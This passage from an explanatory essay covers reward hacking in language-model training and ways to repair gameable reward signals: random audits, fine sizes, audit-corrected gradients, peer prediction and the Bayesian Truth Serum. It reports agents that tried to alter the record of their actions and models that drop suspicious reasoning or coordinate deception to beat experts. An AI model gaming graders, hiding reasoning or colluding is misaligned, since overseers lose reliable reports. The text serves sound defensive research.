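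The Hugging Face incident was a similar but accidental test. The agents had read the paper describing their benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so many looked for ways to alter the record of their actions. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could not have learned to prepare for it from their scores in this evaluation.

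If a model tries to find out how a grader works before doing so has increased its reward, that is evidence for the same conclusion. An exploit that appears the first time the model encounters a new grader is also evidence, although a habit learned on similar tasks could produce it too.

A model's written reasoning is useful but less reliable evidence. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, the reasoning contained an explicit rationale in only 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes. Training that penalises suspicious reasoning can also teach a model to leave out such reasoning while still exploiting the reward.

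Even a model that reasons clearly about its grader may not simply want the highest score for itself. Some of the agents in July ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. Reinforcement could still be the cause of such reasoning. If thinking about the grader leads to higher rewards, training makes that kind of thinking more common, as it does with goblins, and o3's growing preference for the grading algorithm fits this explanation. METR's investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training, so it doesn't show how much of that behaviour earlier rewards had taught them.

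## Repairing a signal with outcomes, random audits and peer comparison

Some faults can be fixed by changing the scoring or selection rules. A proper scoring rule can replace an improper one, a lottery weighted by scores can replace a winner-takes-all prize, a deduction can cancel the benefit of being selected, and choosing actions at random can reveal outcomes that a fixed choice would hide. None of these changes helps when the reward depends only on how an output looks or when a verifier accepts wrong outputs, because the signal then lacks information about whether the output is right. The developer has to get that information elsewhere or limit the harm caused by not having it.

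| Fault | Repair | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward ignores the facts | Score against a fact | Waiting for it or looking it up | Covers only claims that someone can settle |
| Checking every output costs too much | Audit a random sample | Auditors' time and noisier training | Errors that the auditors also miss |
| Nobody can check the outputs | Compare reports with other reports | More computing | Shared errors and coordination |
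| No new information is available | Drift penalties and ensembles | Slower learning | The errors stay in the signal |

### Scoring against a fact

If the developer in the bridge example looks up the opening date, she can replace the reward model's score with a Brier score, and the wording that scores best then depends on what the policy knows. Developers can establish other facts by running a program, finishing an experiment or waiting for an election. Waiting is often too slow for training, so developers of forecasting models use events that have already happened but that the model has not seen.

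The policy must not be able to change the fact its report is scored against, or the record of that fact. A forecast that causes a bank run changes the fact, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to change the record of what they had done. The reward must also give enough weight to correctness. Otherwise, the policy can earn a perfect confidence score by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in them. Even then, the reward covers only the claims that someone has checked, and a long text may contain dozens of claims.

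### What randomness can and cannot do

Adding noise that averages zero to a reward model's scores doesn't make them harder to game. The expected reward for an output y is still R(x, y), so the same output is best, though training takes longer to find it.

Choosing a grader at random for each output has the same weakness. If grader k has a probability w_k of being chosen, the expected reward is

w₁ · R₁(x, y) + w₂ · R₂(x, y) + …,

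which is the score of the average grader. Suppose three equally likely graders score "certainly" above "probably" by 0.85, 0.50 and −0.30. The average difference is 0.35, so the policy does best to write "certainly" whatever it believes. An exploit that fools only one of the three does earn less than it would if that grader marked everything, but averaging all three scores has the same effect without the noise.

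Random monitoring doesn't help either. Moya and colleagues show that their proof about the limits of the training record also covers monitors that use random numbers.

A test suite that draws three new lists for every sorting program would catch the fake program that stores its answers. The fake program would fail because the suite runs it on lists whose answers it has not stored, which reveals something new about the program. The randomness is not essential, since a fixed suite of a million lists would do nearly as well.

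Random audits work the same way. Someone checks a few accepted outputs against the task itself and penalizes the wrong ones. If the chance of an audit is ρ and the penalty is F, the expected reward for an accepted error falls from 1 to 1 − ρF, while a correct output still earns 1. Checking only a few outputs saves labour, and choosing them at random means that any kind of output could be audited.

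### How large the fine must be

If an accepted error gains 1 and an audit catches it with probability ρ, a fine of F makes the expected reward 1 − ρF. This is negative only when the fine exceeds 1/ρ, so if audits catch the error 5 per cent of the time, the fine must exceed 20. If the audit also cancels the original reward, the fine need only exceed 19, because the policy then keeps its gain of 1 only 95 per cent of the time.

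Both figures assume that the policy would otherwise produce a rejected output, which earns 0. If an honest attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success, the error only has to earn less than 0.6, so any fine above 8 is enough.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how few audits are enough when the largest fine is limited. In their example, students mark their own home exams on a scale from 0 to 1, and the teacher can retest some of them in class. She wants honesty to be every student's best strategy, and she never wants to give an honest student less than her true score. If a student caught lying gets a grade of −F, and m is the lowest grade that anyone else can get, the teacher should audit a claim r above m with probability

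(r − m)/(r + F).

A liar then expects exactly m, whatever she claims. With m = 0 and F = 19, the teacher audits 5 per cent of students who claim full marks and 2.6 per cent of those who claim half marks. If the teacher can only cancel a liar's grade, F is 0, and with m = 0 she has to audit everyone who claims a score above 0. Raising m to 0.5 cuts the audits of full-mark claims to 50 per cent, but she then gives too high a grade to every student whose true score is below 0.5.

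Meir and colleagues prove that, for a given largest fine, any other rule that meets the teacher's requirements with fewer audits must inflate grades more. For the distribution of scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, auditing only 20 per cent of students under the rule keeps average grade inflation below 5 per cent of the grade, even with F = 0.

### Why rare audits give noisy training signals

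A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns about the fine only when an audit catches one of its outputs, whereas a student can read the rules beforehand. At an audit rate of 5 per cent, an exploit is rewarded 19 times on average before the first fine, and each reward makes the exploit more common.

Suppose the fine is 40, twice the minimum. An accepted error then earns 1 most of the time and −39 one time in twenty. Its average reward is −1, with a standard deviation of 8.7, so it takes about 300 such errors for the average to be two standard errors below zero. With a fine of 21, just above the minimum, it takes about 33,500. A developer who audited every output could get the same average of −1 with a fine of 2 and no noise.

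Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can make the fine useless. If the verifier wrongly accepts one output in a group of eight and rejects the other seven, the accepted output's reward of 1 becomes an advantage of 2.65 when it isn't audited. When it is audited, any fine above 1 gives an advantage of −2.65, because the division removes the effect of the fine's size. At a 5 per cent audit rate the average advantage is 2.38, so training reinforces the error whether the fine is 20 or 20,000. In this group, the developer would have to audit more than half of the accepted outputs to discourage the error. Leaving out the division makes the size of the fine matter again, but also brings back the noise.

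### When auditors make mistakes

If auditors miss half of the errors they examine, the fine has to double. False alarms push the policy away from good work. Suppose 1 per cent of accepted outputs are wrong, and auditors spot every error they check but also mark 2 per cent of the correct outputs they check as wrong. Auditors who check 5 per cent of 10,000 accepted outputs will then fine about 5 errors and about 10 correct outputs, so about two thirds of the fines will fall on correct outputs.

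A larger problem arises when the auditors and the verifier make the same mistakes. An output that fools both keeps its full reward, and it becomes relatively more attractive because the fines reduce the reward for outputs the auditors catch.

Meir and colleagues examine audits that are right only on average, such as a retest on which an honest student may have a bad day. Under a fixed fine, she could lose heavily for telling the truth. They instead combine the audit probability and the two grades so that every student faces a proper scoring rule in expectation. In the simplest version, the teacher audits a claim c with probability c. An unaudited student gets 1/4 + c, and an audited one who scores s gets 2s − 3/4. A student whose average score is p then expects

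(1 − c)(1/4 + c) + c(2p − 3/4) = 1/4 + p² − (c − p)².

The last term is the loss from misreporting. A student with an average of 0.6 expects a score of 0.61 if she is honest and 0.52 if she claims 0.9.

The formula also applies to a language model's stated confidence. If c is the confidence and s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward equals correctness plus one Brier term plus 1/4. A developer could therefore train on that reward while checking only a fraction c of the answers given with confidence c. This avoids most of the checking for low-confidence answers but little of it for high-confidence ones.

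In the exam, the extra marks make the grades less accurate. A student who knows nothing gets a quarter of full marks on average, and if abilities are spread evenly, the teacher still audits half the class. Other versions reduce this excess but need more audits or larger fines. All versions rely on unbiased retests, so they don't protect against auditors who consistently favour the wrong outputs.

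### Using audits to correct the update

Moya and colleagues use audits to change the training update itself. Ordinary training follows g, the gradient of the chance that the verifier accepts an output. Let h be the gradient of the chance that an output is wrong and the verifier accepts it. Their *projected audit correction* has four steps.

1. Audit each accepted output with a known probability ρ.
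2. Estimate h from the errors found, giving each a weight of 1/ρ to stand in for those nobody audited.
3. Remove the part of h that lies along g, leaving h⊥.
4. Update the model in the direction g − λ · h⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

The third step is needed because correct outputs and errors depend on the same parameters, so making errors less likely can make correct outputs less likely too. Since h⊥ is perpendicular to g, the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance is growing at that moment. Every accepted output is either correct or an error, so any probability the correction removes from errors goes to correct outputs.

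Ordinary training changes the chance of an accepted error at the rate h · g, and the correction lowers that rate by λ‖h⊥‖². Errors therefore become rarer, and correct outputs more common, when

λ‖h⊥‖² > h · g.

The proof assumes exact gradients, correct audit labels, a verifier that never rejects a correct output, and audits that cover every accepted error the policy produces. Partial coverage can be enough if the missed errors respond to the same parameter changes as the errors found. The correction has no effect if h lies entirely along g.

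Skipping the third step gives a *raw* correction, g − λh. In the theory, this is the same as fining each audited error λ/ρ. Errors have negative value once λ exceeds 1, which is the same threshold as before, a fine of 1/ρ.

The language-model experiment used the digit-replacement task in which ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2 per cent of outputs correct. Moya and colleagues combined 16 sets of replacement rules with 64 inputs to make 1,024 tasks, and used 608 for training, 208 for checking progress and 208 for testing. The test tasks paired rules and inputs that the model had seen separately but not together. The table gives averages over five training runs, each with 320 sampled outputs.

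| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with raw correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with raw correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

The projection sped up training but didn't improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, 85.0 per cent of outputs were correct with the projection and 65.6 per cent with the raw correction. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for full auditing.

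Two features of the experiment made rare audits work better than the earlier arithmetic suggests. Moya and colleagues scaled each correction to about the length of the ordinary update, so a heavily weighted audit could not cause a very large step. The exploit was also common from the start, so auditors found it at once. If only one accepted output in 1,000 had been wrong, 72 audits would have had about a 7 per cent chance of finding an error. The audit labels came from an exact automatic check, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when auditors make mistakes.

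### Paying a report for predicting other reports

For some questions there is no fact to look up and no auditor who knows better than the model. *Peer prediction* scores a report by how much it helps to predict what others report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and another model, the *expert*, estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without and then with a second model's answer to read. The second model earns

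ln(probability with its answer) − ln(probability without it).

If a model's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, the model scores ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Each model's total includes its scores from every pairing and every expert.

This differs from rewarding models for agreeing. Suppose 80 per cent of models answer "yes". A model that has concluded "yes" estimates a probability of 0.85 that another will say "yes", and one that has concluded "no" estimates 0.6. The expert knows these figures too. The table shows the expected reward for a model that has concluded "no".

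| Its report | Paid 1 for matching another model | Peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "Yes" | 0.60 | −0.08 |

Under the agreement payment, the model does better by joining the majority. Under peer prediction, answering "yes" would lead the expert to forecast 0.85, while the model's own probability is 0.6. Because the log score is strictly proper, that forecast has a lower expected score under the model's probability than the forecast an honest answer would produce.

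Qiu and colleagues prove the standard guarantee for the case where all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs and the experts are honest. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. They also prove an approximate version for models with differing priors, provided there are enough models and experts and all come from the same population.

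The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well. But the second training used a fixed set of already scored answers, so it didn't test what a policy would learn from many rounds of optimising the score.

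The method also identified deceptive models more reliably when the expert was much weaker. With a 360-million-parameter expert, an honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model outscored a deceptive copy on 80 per cent of questions. When a 7-billion-parameter model was the expert for copies of itself, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on only 53 per cent. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can often work out the answer alone, so another model's answer helps it little. Scoring the whole question set took 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 for a direct judge.

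A high score is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Across individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Across topics within a subject, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where topics with higher scores tended to have lower accuracy. A developer would need some questions with known answers to find out whether an expert is useful in a particular subject.

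### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Answers score higher if they are more common than respondents predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues used this score as a GRPO reward to reduce sycophancy, treating 64 outputs from one model as the respondents.

An output's reward has two parts. The *information score* is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its answer's actual share and the predicted share (a geometric mean of the predictions). If 30 per cent of outputs say "false" when all of them predicted 20 per cent, each "false" earns ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and each "true" earns ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. The *prediction score* is a penalty that is zero when the output's prediction matches the actual shares.

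Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group whose members predict as well as they can, repeating the user's view gets a model less reward on average than giving its own answer. The proof only compares rewards, so it doesn't show that training will reduce sycophancy.

In the main experiment, the Truth Serum cut the share of true-or-false answers that changed under pressure from the user from 23 to 4 per cent, and raised accuracy under pressure from 80 to 93 per cent. When GRPO used correct answers as the reward, 5 per cent of answers changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples with correct answers lowered the share to 1 per cent and used about an eightieth of the computing. The Truth Serum is therefore attractive mainly when correct answers are scarce.

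Other results weaken the explanation. On the same test, three other models hardly changed, though one of them had started at only 10 per cent. The prediction score alone, which doesn't depend on the model's answer, lowered the share by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full reward. Mytsyk and colleagues say their theory can't explain this. With the information score alone, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

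### Shared errors and coordination

The values in the peer-prediction table do not depend on whether "no" is true. If two models have learned the same falsehood, each one's answer helps predict the other's, and both receive the same score as they would for shared knowledge. Language models learn from overlapping text, so shared falsehoods are likely. Mytsyk and colleagues cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who warn that polling models does not consistently improve accuracy and can amplify shared misconceptions.

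The problem is worse when all the respondents are samples from one model, since a firmly held misconception will appear in nearly all of them. If they are unanimous and predict unanimity, the Truth Serum scores each one zero, which gives training no basis for correcting the misconception. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward targets the model's belief, which may be wrong.

The other weakness is coordination. As in the label-swapping problem described earlier, a group that reverses every answer earns the same under the Truth Serum as an honest group. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the starting model being mostly honest, since any mixture of honest and reversed answers earns less than either alone. That protects a model that begins honest, but it would equally keep a model that begins by reversing its answers from becoming honest.

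Qiu and colleagues' guarantee covers one model deceiving alone. In a group of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored below the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a deceiver would generally have scored higher by switching to honesty, even when most of the group was deceiving. That result is encouraging, but it comes from one set of models that had not trained together to beat the expert.

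### Drift penalties and ensembles

A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far training can exploit an error. Moya and colleagues calculate this limit for a verifier that gives rewards of 0 or 1. If the starting model's acceptance rate is a and the penalty has weight β, exact training keeps the KL divergence from the starting model below (1 − a)/β. A divergence of K can change the chance that the model makes an error the verifier accepts by at most √(K/2).

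Suppose the starting model's acceptance rate is 70 per cent, and the developer wants to guarantee that errors rise by no more than 10 percentage points. She needs K to be at most 0.02, so β must be at least 15. The same inequality also limits any rise in correct outputs to 10 points. With β at 0.001, as in the gene experiment, the bound on K is 300, which is too large to guarantee any limit on errors.

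The penalty doesn't depend on which accepted outputs are correct, so it limits the size of a change but not its direction. If the starting model already makes many accepted errors, the trained policy may keep them. If training has made the policy more accurate than the starting model, the penalty pulls it back towards the old errors.

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models. Averaging their scores recreates the average grader. Taking the lowest score is stricter because an output must score well on every model. If three models each overrate a bad output 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three do so once in a million. Reward models trained on the same raters' judgments have related errors, so the real rate may be far higher. Moya and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found in 2024 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate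 it.

The lowest of several reward models' scores is still a fixed function of the prompt and the output, and it keeps any preference that all the models share. An ensemble of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested would therefore still tend to favour unhedged wrong answers over hedged ones.

Auditors can still use disagreement within an ensemble to choose which outputs to check. The developer should also keep auditing some outputs on which the models agree, because these include the errors the models share, and because the 1/ρ weighting can't account for outputs that have no chance of being audited.
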